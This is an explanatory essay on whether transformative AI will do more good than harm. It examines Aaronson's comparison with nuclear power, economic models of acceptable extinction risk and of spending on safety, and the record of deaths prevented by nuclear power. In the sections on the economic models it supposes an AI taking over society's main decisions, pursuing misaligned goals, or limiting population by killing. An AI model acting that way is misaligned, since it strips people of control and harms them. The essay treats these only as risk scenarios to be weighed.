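# Can we tell whether transformative AI will do more good than harm? The question and the comparison with nuclear technology

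## The question and the argument from nuclear power

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effect rather than by how it works, so a machine could be transformative without resembling a human mind. *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, a 2022 introductory essay from Our World in Data, contrasts it with human-level AI, which can do the whole range of intellectual tasks people can do. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has tried to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, defined the effect as growth in world output of 20 to 30 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent in recent decades. Both definitions leave open whether the change would be good, and the essay describes possible outcomes ranging from a healthy and wealthy future for humanity to its destruction.

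For years, mostly specialists argued about which of these to expect. Then in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, had accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Other people are confidently optimistic about AI. One reply to both groups is that people were once just as sure about nuclear power.

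### What "more good than harm" means

The net impact of a technology is all the good it does minus all the harm, measured against the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. For example, a power station that kills ten people over its lifetime may still have a positive net impact if the station that would otherwise have been built there would have killed a hundred. The sign of a net impact is whether it is positive or negative.

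Nobody can observe a technology's net impact in advance, so people reason about its expected net impact, which is the average of the possible net impacts, each weighted by its probability. If a technology has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 10 units of welfare and a 10 per cent chance of bringing a loss of 50, its expected net impact is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4. If the chance of the loss is 20 per cent instead, the expected net impact is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so a change of ten percentage points is enough to make it negative. In both cases, the actual impact will be either +10 or −50, not the average. Someone who approved of the technology at +4 and then lived through the loss may therefore have judged well on the information available.

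With AI, the loss that dominates such sums is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its probability is hard to estimate. A motor insurer gets probabilities from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one, and has millions of drivers to count. Transformative AI has no comparable set of cases. If the class is "changes on the scale of the industrial revolution", Our World in Data counts two members. If it is "powerful technologies that frightened the public", it includes nuclear power and many other technologies. People instead give subjective probabilities, numbers stating how strongly they expect an event. The odds that alarmed the public in September 2026 were of this kind.

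### Aaronson's argument in steps

The best-known appeal to the nuclear case is a short passage by Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, a post of February 2023 on his blog. Filan (2023), interviewing him for a podcast on AI safety, introduced him as a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was spending a year at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. Microsoft had just released a chatbot that declared its love to a newspaper reporter, and people were writing to Aaronson to say that the AI companies were risking the future of humanity. His post asks whether systems like GPT, the language model underneath both products, ought to exist at all. The nuclear passage comes late in it and runs like this:

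1. In the 1970s and 1980s the opponents of nuclear power were certain that they were right. They were fighting the spread of nuclear weapons, meltdowns like Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and radioactive waste. Aaronson has never read of one who had "a smidgen of doubt".
2. They succeeded in tying nuclear power up in bureaucracy and driving up its cost, and so forced a greater reliance on fossil fuels.
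3. The fossil fuels created the conditions for today's climate catastrophe. The activists were therefore damaging the human future they meant to save, and their certainty was "as misplaced as it's possible to be".
4. The verdict might reverse once more. If the warming from fossil fuels turns out to be the only thing that staves off another ice age, the activists will have saved civilization after all.
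5. For this reason he declines to endorse anyone's detailed scenario for AI in the coming decades, whether utopian or dystopian, however many hours of confident argument come with it.

Steps 2 and 3 rest on a counterfactual, which readers quickly challenged. One commenter under the post replied that Aaronson was assuming a world with many more reactors would have gone well, which is far from obvious. Another credited the early activists with helping to bring about the rules that made nuclear technology responsible. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, made the same point more strongly, arguing that nuclear power looks clean and safe today partly because governments regulated it heavily and the industry grew slowly. Whether the activists really held nuclear power back is a historical question. What they could have known also matters. Another reader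 suggested that many of them expected oil to run out soon anyway. If so, they made a reasonable bet that went wrong, and "misplaced" is too harsh a word for their certainty.

Without step 4, the history of nuclear power would be a plain warning against fear of new technology, which would favour the AI optimists. Step 4 adds that later events could always reverse the verdict on nuclear power, so neither side can claim the history as support. But the ice age is only a possibility, and Aaronson attaches no probability to it. Anyone can invent a chain of events in which the eradication of smallpox ends in disaster, and nobody concludes that the value of eradicating smallpox is unknown. Step 4 matters only if reversals are likely enough, or large enough, to shift the expected net impact.

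The move to step 5 also has a gap. The activists' mistake, if they made one, was to conclude that nuclear power does more harm than good, whereas Aaronson refuses to endorse a story about a sequence of events. There is a simpler reason to distrust such stories, which does not depend on history. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Our World in Data makes the related observation that any particular scenario involves a whole range of assumptions about the world in which the AI appears. Aaronson seems to have this in mind too, since he complains about people who explain why each possible loophole in their scenario is improbable. The nuclear case illustrates how certain people can be while they are wrong, but not how often that happens.

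### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

It is tempting to take more from the passage than is in it. Three claims lie close together:

- Detailed scenarios of AI's future deserve little confidence.
- The sign of AI's net impact is unknown.
- No policy towards AI is better supported than any other.

We can doubt particular scenarios and still know the sign of the overall effect. A doctor cannot predict which illness a heavy smoker will get, or when, but can still say that smoking is bad for him. Even when the sign is unknown, some policies can be better than others. It may be best to test a technology in small steps, or to delay it while people learn more, because only some mistakes allow a second try. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) argues that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution and research when the stakes are high. When he reads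 a confident dismissal of AI risk, he often cannot tell whether the writer thinks the risk is negligible, which is a claim about the facts, or thinks people should ignore a risk that is not negligible, which is a claim about how to decide.

Aaronson draws only the conclusion about scenarios. He comes close to agnosticism about whether AI will do more good than harm, but does not declare it. Asked whether AI can help with civilization's other crises, he answers that he does not know but wants to see what happens when people try. In a reply below the post, however, he rejects one scenario outright, calling it "utterly implausible" that the first person an AI harms would die along with everyone else, since an AI would need trial and error to learn how to kill. In the same reply he grants that AI might someday destroy humanity.

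He does take a position on policy, arguing against shutting the systems down and closing the post with the advice that "until we learn more, we should hold our fire". He knew of no deaths that ChatGPT had caused among its hundred million users at the time, and he feared that safety advocates would lose public support by raising false alarms over a rude chatbot. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban without doing damage, and he was intensely curious. These reasons have little to do with reactors. He does not oppose restricting technology in general, since he accepts heavy restrictions on nuclear weapons. In a similar argument the same year, the economist Tyler Cowen also started from the claim that the future is unforeseeable and concluded that we should go ahead. Both men need further reasons for their policy, because unpredictability alone does not justify it.

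### Two per cent

In the February post, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. Aaronson, who distrusts forecasts, meant this as a risk he might accept, not an estimate of what AI will do. One reader multiplied it by the world's population and got an expected 160 million deaths. Another thought the probability of AI doom could not reasonably be lower than 0.3, far above what Aaronson said he would accept, and called his position inconsistent.

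Some took the 0.02 for his estimate of the danger, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why it was so low. Aaronson answered in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* in March 2023 that he had never offered it as an estimate. He then gave estimates that depended on how the question was worded. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century well above 2 per cent, and he expected AI to be involved somehow in whatever happens, because people will be using it for everything. He gave about 2 per cent to the narrower claim that the race to build generative AI will play a central causal part in human extinction, and a similar probability, "maybe even a higher one", to its playing a central part in saving humanity. On balance, he favoured proceeding with AI research "with extreme caution". The first commenter reasonably asked how extreme caution differs from the regular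 kind, as the post contains no test for when to stop.

The two figures don't settle whether the expected effect is positive or negative. If the survival of humanity is worth 1,000 units, a 2 per cent chance of losing it subtracts 20 from the expected value and a 2 per cent chance of saving it adds 20. These cancel, so the sign depends on all the less dramatic futures. If the chance of rescue is 3 per cent instead, the balance of the two extremes is +10, and at 1 per cent it is −10. A change of one percentage point is enough to make that balance positive or negative, and nobody has data that would establish the right figure. Aaronson concedes that his probability may rest on other subjective probabilities and ultimately on "made-up numbers".

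The estimate is consistent with his scepticism about scenarios. Extinction with AI at the centre could happen in many ways, and a person can put a probability on it without believing any one story about how it would happen. Putting 2 per cent on each extreme also leaves most of the probability on futures he declines to describe. But 2 per cent is a fairly bold number, because it implies 98 per cent confidence that the AI race will not be central to human extinction. The lesson he takes from the activists, that people can feel sure and be wrong, applies equally to low and high estimates. Nothing in the nuclear story favours 2 per cent over 20. His low figure comes mainly from doubts about whether a very intelligent machine would pursue a senseless goal. He also does not seem to hold it very steadily. A few weeks later, in *Quips are what I've got*, Aaronson (2023) described switching between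 opposed views of civilization's future, each confidently held while it lasts, as the eye does with the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations.

In his later posts, Aaronson still doubts specific scenarios, but nearly all his surrounding views have shifted. His 2025 post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses the book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. He was "not nearly as confident" of doom as they were, but he came away convinced that governments must become more cautious. By September 2026, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) saw "enormous uncertainty" about what the rest of our lives will look like, but no real uncertainty that they will mostly revolve around AI. He was therefore sure that AI's impact would be large, but not whether it would be good or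 bad. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. This complicates the nuclear argument, because Yudkowsky also made confident predictions, which most computer scientists dismissed for years. Anyone who counts the antinuclear activists as evidence against confidence has to count him as evidence on the other side.

The argument succeeds only if the nuclear record is roughly as Aaronson describes it: opponents were certain, changed what societies built, and made the world worse as a result. Judgements about AI, including hopeful ones, must also be similar enough to those opponents' judgements that the failure of the nuclear predictions counts against them. The argument casts doubt on scenarios, but concluding that we don't know whether AI will do more good than harm, or that we should be indifferent between policies,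 requires further premises that the passage doesn't contain.

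## What has to be added up to call a technology good or bad

The expected net impact of AI is a sum over all the futures it might bring. To calculate it, we list the ways the unknown facts might turn out, such as whether powerful AI is easy or hard to control, and compare two worlds in each case:

Expected net impact = p₁ × (W₁ − V₁) + p₂ × (W₂ − V₂) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first case, W₁ is how well the world goes in that case with the technology, and V₁ is how well it goes without it. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and the world without AI is worth 100 either way. If the world with AI is worth 140 when control is easy and 40 when it is hard, the expected net impact is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−60) = −10.

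### The choices inside the sum

Nobody can specify W or V without first making some choices. In V, the world without AI, the economy would still grow, doctors would still find cures, and there would still be other risks, such as pandemics. What V contains also depends on who is deciding. If humanity as a whole is choosing whether to build transformative AI, V is a world that never gets it. For a single company, V is probably a world in which a rival builds it some months later, so the company's decision could matter little even if AI matters enormously.

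Whether a technology is judged good or bad can depend on when the judgment is made. Chlorofluorocarbons replaced refrigerants that poisoned people or caught fire, and anyone assessing them in 1970 would have found almost nothing but benefits. In 1974 chemists discovered that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

The verdict also depends on whose welfare counts and how we combine it. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026), compares three rules. Adding up everyone's welfare can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Averaging it can favour a small population, and the paper points out that a powerful AI following this rule might limit the population by anything from birth control to killing. Looking only at the worst-off person gives no credit to a technology that enriches everybody else.

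Adding up different kinds of benefits and harms requires a common unit, and economists often use money. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a risk that will kill one of them, economists put the value of a life at $10 million. This works well enough for road safety, but it is less obvious that it works for large risks, since someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death would not usually accept $10 million to die for certain.

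Economists usually give welfare less weight the further in the future it occurs. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 5 per cent as much as welfare today, while at 0.2 per cent it counts for about 82 per cent as much. Many philosophers think that a person's birth date should not matter, in which case the welfare of future generations can outweigh everything that happens to people now alive.

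### When a gamble breaks even

A model with two outcomes shows how much these choices matter. Suppose AI has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with loss L, and otherwise brings a gain g. The expected net impact is (1 − p) × g − p × L. AI is worth the risk only if this is positive, which means p must be less than g/(g + L).

Suppose the remaining lives of everyone now alive are worth 1 in total. If AI would make those lives a quarter better, and a catastrophe would end them, then g = 0.25, L = 1 and the break-even probability is 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent. Suppose that including future generations raises L to 1,000. If AI benefits only people now alive, g stays at 0.25 and the break-even probability falls to about 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000. If the gain is permanent, every future generation is also a quarter better off, so g rises to 250 and the break-even probability returns to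 20 per cent.

| What counts | Gain g | Loss L | Break-even probability | Expected net impact if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 0.25 | 1 | 20% | +0.19 |
| Future generations too, with a temporary gain | 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.025% | −49.8 |
| Future generations too, with a permanent gain | 250 | 1,000 | 20% | +187.5 |

So three people can agree that the risk is 5 per cent and still disagree about whether AI will do more good than harm. Caring about the distant future favours caution if the world would eventually have become just as prosperous without AI, because AI then only brings that prosperity forward, while extinction is permanent. But if some benefits would never have come without AI, those gains last as long as the loss from extinction would, so caring about the distant future does not automatically favour caution.

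Leaving future people out can make very large risks acceptable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist and asks when they should want superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Under the break-even formula, if the average living person has 40 years left and successful AI would add another 160, the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is 160/200, or 80 per cent.

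Bostrom does not present this way of counting as the whole of ethics. His preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that other important factors would also help decide the best timeline. In the discussion of the paper, one reader feared that people would quote the calculation in favour of speeding up AI, even though it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that this way of counting may be one component of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. It is also less unusual than it sounds. Another reply points out that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, and not much to living foreigners either.

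### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The gains and losses used so far are invented. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) tries to derive them from economic growth and the value people place on their own lives. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone about 10 per cent richer but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Society decides only how many years to keep using it. Jones treats all the growth and all the danger as arriving at once, so the number of years measures how much risk society takes.

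One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as the annual risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, is no greater than the growth rate. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year, which is about six times what the average American consumes in a year. With a 1 per cent risk, the loss in the first year of AI is therefore equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption and the gain is 10 per cent, so society should start. With a 2 per cent risk, the loss is 12 per cent, and society should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and says that experts' uncertainty surely covers both.

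As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. With a 1 per cent risk, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility. Utility is the welfare a person gets from a given level of consumption, and its curvature, which economists write as γ (gamma), measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If today's consumption is 1, and c is consumption in the future, the utility of a year in Jones's model is:

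- 6 + log c when γ = 1, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare;
- 7 − 1/c when γ = 2, so each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

Both formulas give 6 for a year of life today, but they give very different values for a year in a rich future. When γ = 1, utility has no ceiling, and society should use AI for 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is one in three. When γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. When γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2 per cent.

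Because of the curvature of utility, the best choice also differs between rich and poor. At γ = 2 and an annual risk of 2 per cent, the average American should refuse to start, but the same formulas imply that anyone who consumes less than about 86 per cent of the American average should want to go ahead for a while. Most of the world's people consume less than that, and they would share the danger, so it matters a good deal that the model uses an American value of life.

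### What longer lives change

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a one-off risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite at once, which is his version of a technological singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average. The table gives the highest risk that Jones finds acceptable in each case.

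| Curvature γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

These thresholds are again g/(g + L), with L as the welfare of the world without AI. With infinite consumption, γ = 2 and no change in lifespan, utility jumps to its ceiling of 7. Without AI, utility starts at 6 and ordinary growth raises it, so its discounted average over the future is 6.5. The gain is therefore 0.5, the loss is 6.5, and the threshold is 0.5/7, or 7.1 per cent. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, which is one reason he takes the lower rows more seriously.

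Longer lives raise the level of existential risk worth accepting, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. Jones describes reductions in mortality as being "in the same units" as existential risk. In his model, the weight on future welfare shrinks by 1 per cent a year for impatience, after allowing for births, and by another 1 per cent for deaths. A steady stream of welfare is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50, times one year's welfare. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. Risking the 50 for a chance of 67 is worthwhile if the chance of losing everything is below 25 per cent, even if no one becomes richer.

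Less discounting widens the gap between the benefits of higher consumption and longer life. Jones lowers the discount rate until the weight on future welfare falls by only 0.55 per cent a year without AI. At γ = 2, the threshold for infinite consumption alone drops from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because more future welfare is at stake and ordinary growth would have provided much of the wealth anyway. But if AI also halves the death rate, the weight falls by only 0.05 per cent a year, so the future is worth 11 times as much and the threshold is 91 per cent.

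That second figure depends heavily on the number of people. In the model, births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster for ever. To show that endless growth is not essential, Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, which justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent if welfare is summed without discounting. But if births halved as lifespans doubled, the population would stay the same size, and longer lives would add nothing to the sum. So someone who thinks AI would be good mainly because it would spare living people from death is using a different idea of welfare from the one in Jones's example.

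### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and considers how much to spend on making it safer. This question has an answer even if people can't agree on whether AI will do more good than harm. As a benchmark, Jones notes that the United States gave up roughly 4 per cent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per head.

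The right amount to spend depends on how well spending reduces the risk, as well as on how much people are willing to pay. In his baseline case, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is still to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only people alive now. If it also counts an equal number of future people, the best annual spending rises to 29.5 per cent of output.

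Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks between zero and 2 per cent. The best share of output to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and almost always zero in the rest. In the runs where it was zero, the risk was so small, or money did so little to reduce it, that even the first dollar prevented less than a dollar's worth of expected deaths. If we lower the baseline risk to 0.1 per cent and change nothing else, the best amount to spend is also zero. The case for large spending therefore depends on safety research being at least moderately effective, and the simulations' ranges for its effectiveness are assumptions, not measurements.

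### Doom and abundance in Growiec and Prettner

Growiec and Prettner use similar economics but allow catastrophe to come late. They define transformative AI more narrowly than usual, as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Their tree of scenarios has four branching points, each with a probability:

- p₁, that such AI arrives;
- p₂, that it then takes over the main decisions in society;
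- p₃, that its goals are misaligned, meaning that they conflict with human flourishing;
- p₄, that goals which were good at first go wrong later and the AI does not correct them.

Doom, which covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, can come through early or late failure. Its probability is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄. If all four inputs are 50 per cent, this is 12.5 + 6.25, or about 19 per cent. The probability of abundance under a well-behaved AI is then only about 6 per cent, and in the remaining futures either the AI never arrives or people stay in charge. With another set of illustrative inputs from the paper, the probability of doom is 15 per cent and that of abundance is 65 per cent. Doom is about as likely in both cases, but abundance is about ten times as likely in the second. A probability of doom alone therefore leaves out most of what determines whether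 the technology is good or bad on balance.

In their model, the economy can grow by up to 30 per cent a year after an AI takeover, against 1.75 per cent if people keep control. They assume that growth can explode only after a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If an economy under human control could grow by 10 per cent a year, people could have much of the abundance without a takeover, and risking one would be harder to justify.

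Growiec and Prettner's baseline uses a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 per cent and the full 30 per cent growth. Under these assumptions, a benevolent planner would accept an immediate, one-off risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28 per cent. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would accept the gamble only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never accept. In an earlier version of the paper, with a baseline curvature of 2, the limit for immediate risk was about one in 100,000.

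At the same curvature, Jones's thresholds are thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's, mainly because the two analyses differ on the point at which life stops being worth living. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. People are then so far above the minimum that more wealth hardly helps them. At a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, and even at 1.5 it is worth about 430. Jones fixes it at six to match the choices of living Americans. If today's consumption were only 100 times the minimum, Growiec and Prettner's baseline threshold would be about 6 per cent instead of 0.28 per cent. Their finding that only a very small risk is acceptable is therefore much less secure than the general finding that curvature matters.

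Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay each year, for ever, to be certain of a good outcome. Even with a curvature of 1, the more risk-tolerant assumption, removing a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 per cent of all consumption. They conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. But their figure is what people would pay for a guarantee, and no such guarantee is available. A patient might give up most of his income for a certain cure, but it doesn't follow that he should spend it on research with unknown prospects. Jones's estimate is lower partly because he includes an assumption about what the money can achieve.

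### Objections to the models

Neither model treats the end of humanity as worse than the same number of separate deaths. For Jones, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person faces the same danger. He acknowledges that many people see an important difference, and that allowing for it could lower his thresholds. Growiec and Prettner defend the distinction in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), arguing that people can partly insure themselves against their own death by having children, but not against extinction. If they are right, longer lives and existential risk cannot be measured in quite the same units, and the thresholds of 25 to 30 per cent are too high.

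Other objections concern what happens after control is lost. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence will harm people, without considering what incentives it would have to help or harm them. If it sometimes had reason to leave people alive and well, the probability of misalignment would overstate the probability of catastrophe. Both models also give death a utility of zero and assume that life is never worse than death, so they leave out a future of lasting misery that would be worse than extinction. Including such a future would make the possible loss greater than L.

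Using one number for the curvature of the utility function is also a problem. Economists estimate it from ordinary behaviour, such as how people save and how much they work, but the models apply it to infinite wealth and human extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this "uncharted territory" and admit that their utility function cannot separate dislike of risk from the wish for steady consumption over time. They also doubt that a benevolent planner will make the decision. They think a few political leaders and company heads are more likely to make it, and that these people's careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk.

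All these thresholds are useful only to someone who can put a single probability on catastrophe, which may be asking too much. They also apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones notes that it may be best to delay while safety research lowers the risk, and *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. Houlden's original code contained an error. In the corrected version, released in August 2025, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

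## What nuclear power has cost and saved

The first power reactor began supplying a grid in 1954, so much of what people once had to guess about nuclear power is now on record. But the record only covers what happened. Nuclear power's net impact also depends on what would have happened without reactors, and Aaronson's argument depends on what would have happened without the protesters.

### Deaths from accidents

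In April 1986, explosions blew the roof off a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and a fire in the core spread radioactive material across Europe. Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of more than 2,000. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) uses the count by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, which conclusively attributed 43 deaths up to 2006 to radiation: 28 plant staff and emergency workers, and 15 people with thyroid cancer. The World Health Organization expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure, and about 9,000 when it included less contaminated areas of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 eventual deaths.

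The UN committee counted deaths that doctors could trace to radiation, while the other estimates are calculations. Most of these calculations rely on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses. If fallout added one in 100,000 to the lifetime risk of fatal cancer for each of 500 million people, the model would predict 5,000 deaths. About 100 million of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect the extra 5,000 or rule them out. The estimated death toll therefore depends on how far from the reactor the calculation extends and on whether the model holds at low doses, which Kharecha and Hansen doubt.

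At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors, but people nearby received much lower doses of radiation than at Chernobyl. Japan's government has accepted that radiation caused one worker's death from lung cancer. Officials also attribute more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath, many of them among old people who had to leave hospitals and care homes. It is debatable how many of these deaths to attribute to nuclear power, since a smaller evacuation might have prevented many of them.

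To compare the safety of energy sources, we need deaths per unit of electricity, usually the terawatt-hour (TWh), which a large reactor produces in six or seven weeks. Kharecha and Hansen use rates of 28.7 deaths per TWh for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power, covering accidents and air pollution at every stage from mining to waste disposal. They consider renewables about as safe as nuclear power, and Our World in Data gives similar rates, about 0.04 for wind and 0.02 for solar. Nuclear power has a lower death rate than coal or gas whichever estimate of Chernobyl's toll is right. The world's reactors generated roughly 66,000 TWh from 1971 to 2009, so Greenpeace's toll would raise the nuclear rate to about 1.4 deaths per TWh, half the rate for gas and a twentieth of the rate for coal.

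Nuclear technology also has medical uses. Cobalt-60 sterilises medical equipment and treats tumours, and doctors perform tens of millions of scans a year with technetium-99m. Small research reactors make most of technetium-99m's parent isotope, so the world could have had these scans without many power stations. These medical uses count in favour of nuclear technology as a whole, but they are little help in judging whether protesters were right to oppose power stations.

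### What would have replaced the reactors

Kharecha and Hansen, who were climate scientists at NASA and Columbia University, estimated how many deaths nuclear power prevented between 1971 and 2009. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the electricity that reactors generated in each country and year, and assume that coal or gas plants would otherwise have supplied all of it.
2. Decide which fuel replaces each of the world's 441 reactors. If a reactor produced more than 65 per cent of its maximum output, a coal plant replaces it, because coal plants also tend to run most of the time. Otherwise a gas plant does. Worldwide, this gives about 95 per cent coal and 5 per cent gas.
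3. Multiply the electricity from each fuel by its deaths per TWh.
4. Subtract the deaths from nuclear power itself, which come to 4,900.

By this calculation, nuclear power has prevented 1.84 million deaths. The same method applied to emissions gives a saving of greenhouse gases equivalent to 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The estimate for deaths is much less certain than the one for emissions, because the range for coal runs from a quarter of the central death rate to four times it. The number of deaths prevented could therefore be between roughly 460,000 and 7 million. These figures leave out non-fatal illness and deaths from climate change, both of which would favour nuclear power further.

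The assumption in the first step matters even more. The table applies Kharecha and Hansen's rates to other replacements for the same 66,000 TWh.

| What replaces the reactors | Deaths prevented | Emissions prevented (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% coal, 5% gas | 1.84 million | 64 |
| Gas only | about 180,000 | about 36 |
| Wind and solar | about zero | about zero |
| Nothing, because people use less electricity | −4,900 | −4 |

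In the last row nuclear power does slight harm, but the table leaves out whatever people would have lost by using less electricity.

For most of the period, coal is the most plausible replacement for nuclear power. Most existing reactors date from before 1990, and gas plants suitable for running around the clock became available only in the early 1990s. Renewables other than hydropower supplied only 2 per cent of the world's electricity in the 2000s. Critics led by Benjamin Sovacool accused Kharecha and Hansen of treating nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels and of choosing the worst figures for coal. Kharecha and Hansen denied both charges in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013), pointing out that their original paper gives averages with their ranges. The first criticism has more force for the future than for the past,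 because a country choosing between a new reactor and a wind farm today cannot assume that the reactor will save anyone from coal smoke.

### Germany's closures

Germany provides a more direct test because it closed working reactors for political reasons. It had 17 reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident, and it shut eight within days and two more by 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates how other power plants would have operated if those ten reactors had kept running.

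Coal became cheaper and renewables grew rapidly in the same years as the closures, so a simple comparison of Germany before and after 2011 would mislead. The three economists trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records to predict each plant's output from demand, weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants. They ran it once with the reactors closed and once with them operating at 80 per cent of capacity, which left less demand for other plants to meet. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the closures. The model is only moderately accurate for single hours, but it explains 93 per cent of the variation in plants' annual output.

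Nuclear output fell by 53 TWh a year. Hard coal power stations replaced more than half of this (28.5 TWh), and imports, gas and lignite (a low-grade coal) replaced most of the rest. Carbon dioxide emissions from the power sector rose by 13 per cent, and the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion was the value of the lives lost. They valued the reduction in accident risk and nuclear waste at $0.2 billion.

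These deaths are statistical, like most of those in the higher Chernobyl estimates, and no doctor can identify the victims. But researchers have observed the effect of air pollution at everyday levels. Jarvis and colleagues cite a European project covering more than 350,000 people, in which death rates were 7 per cent higher for every 5 extra micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. The size of the German effect is less certain. When the economists used readings from pollution monitors near the power stations to estimate the damage, they got $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion, partly because this method counts only people living within 20 kilometres. Valuing a life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million would cut the total cost to $6.4 billion. If the closures encouraged a large expansion of renewables, the total would be $10.4 billion. The version that Jarvis, Deschenes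 and Jha (2022) published two years later gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

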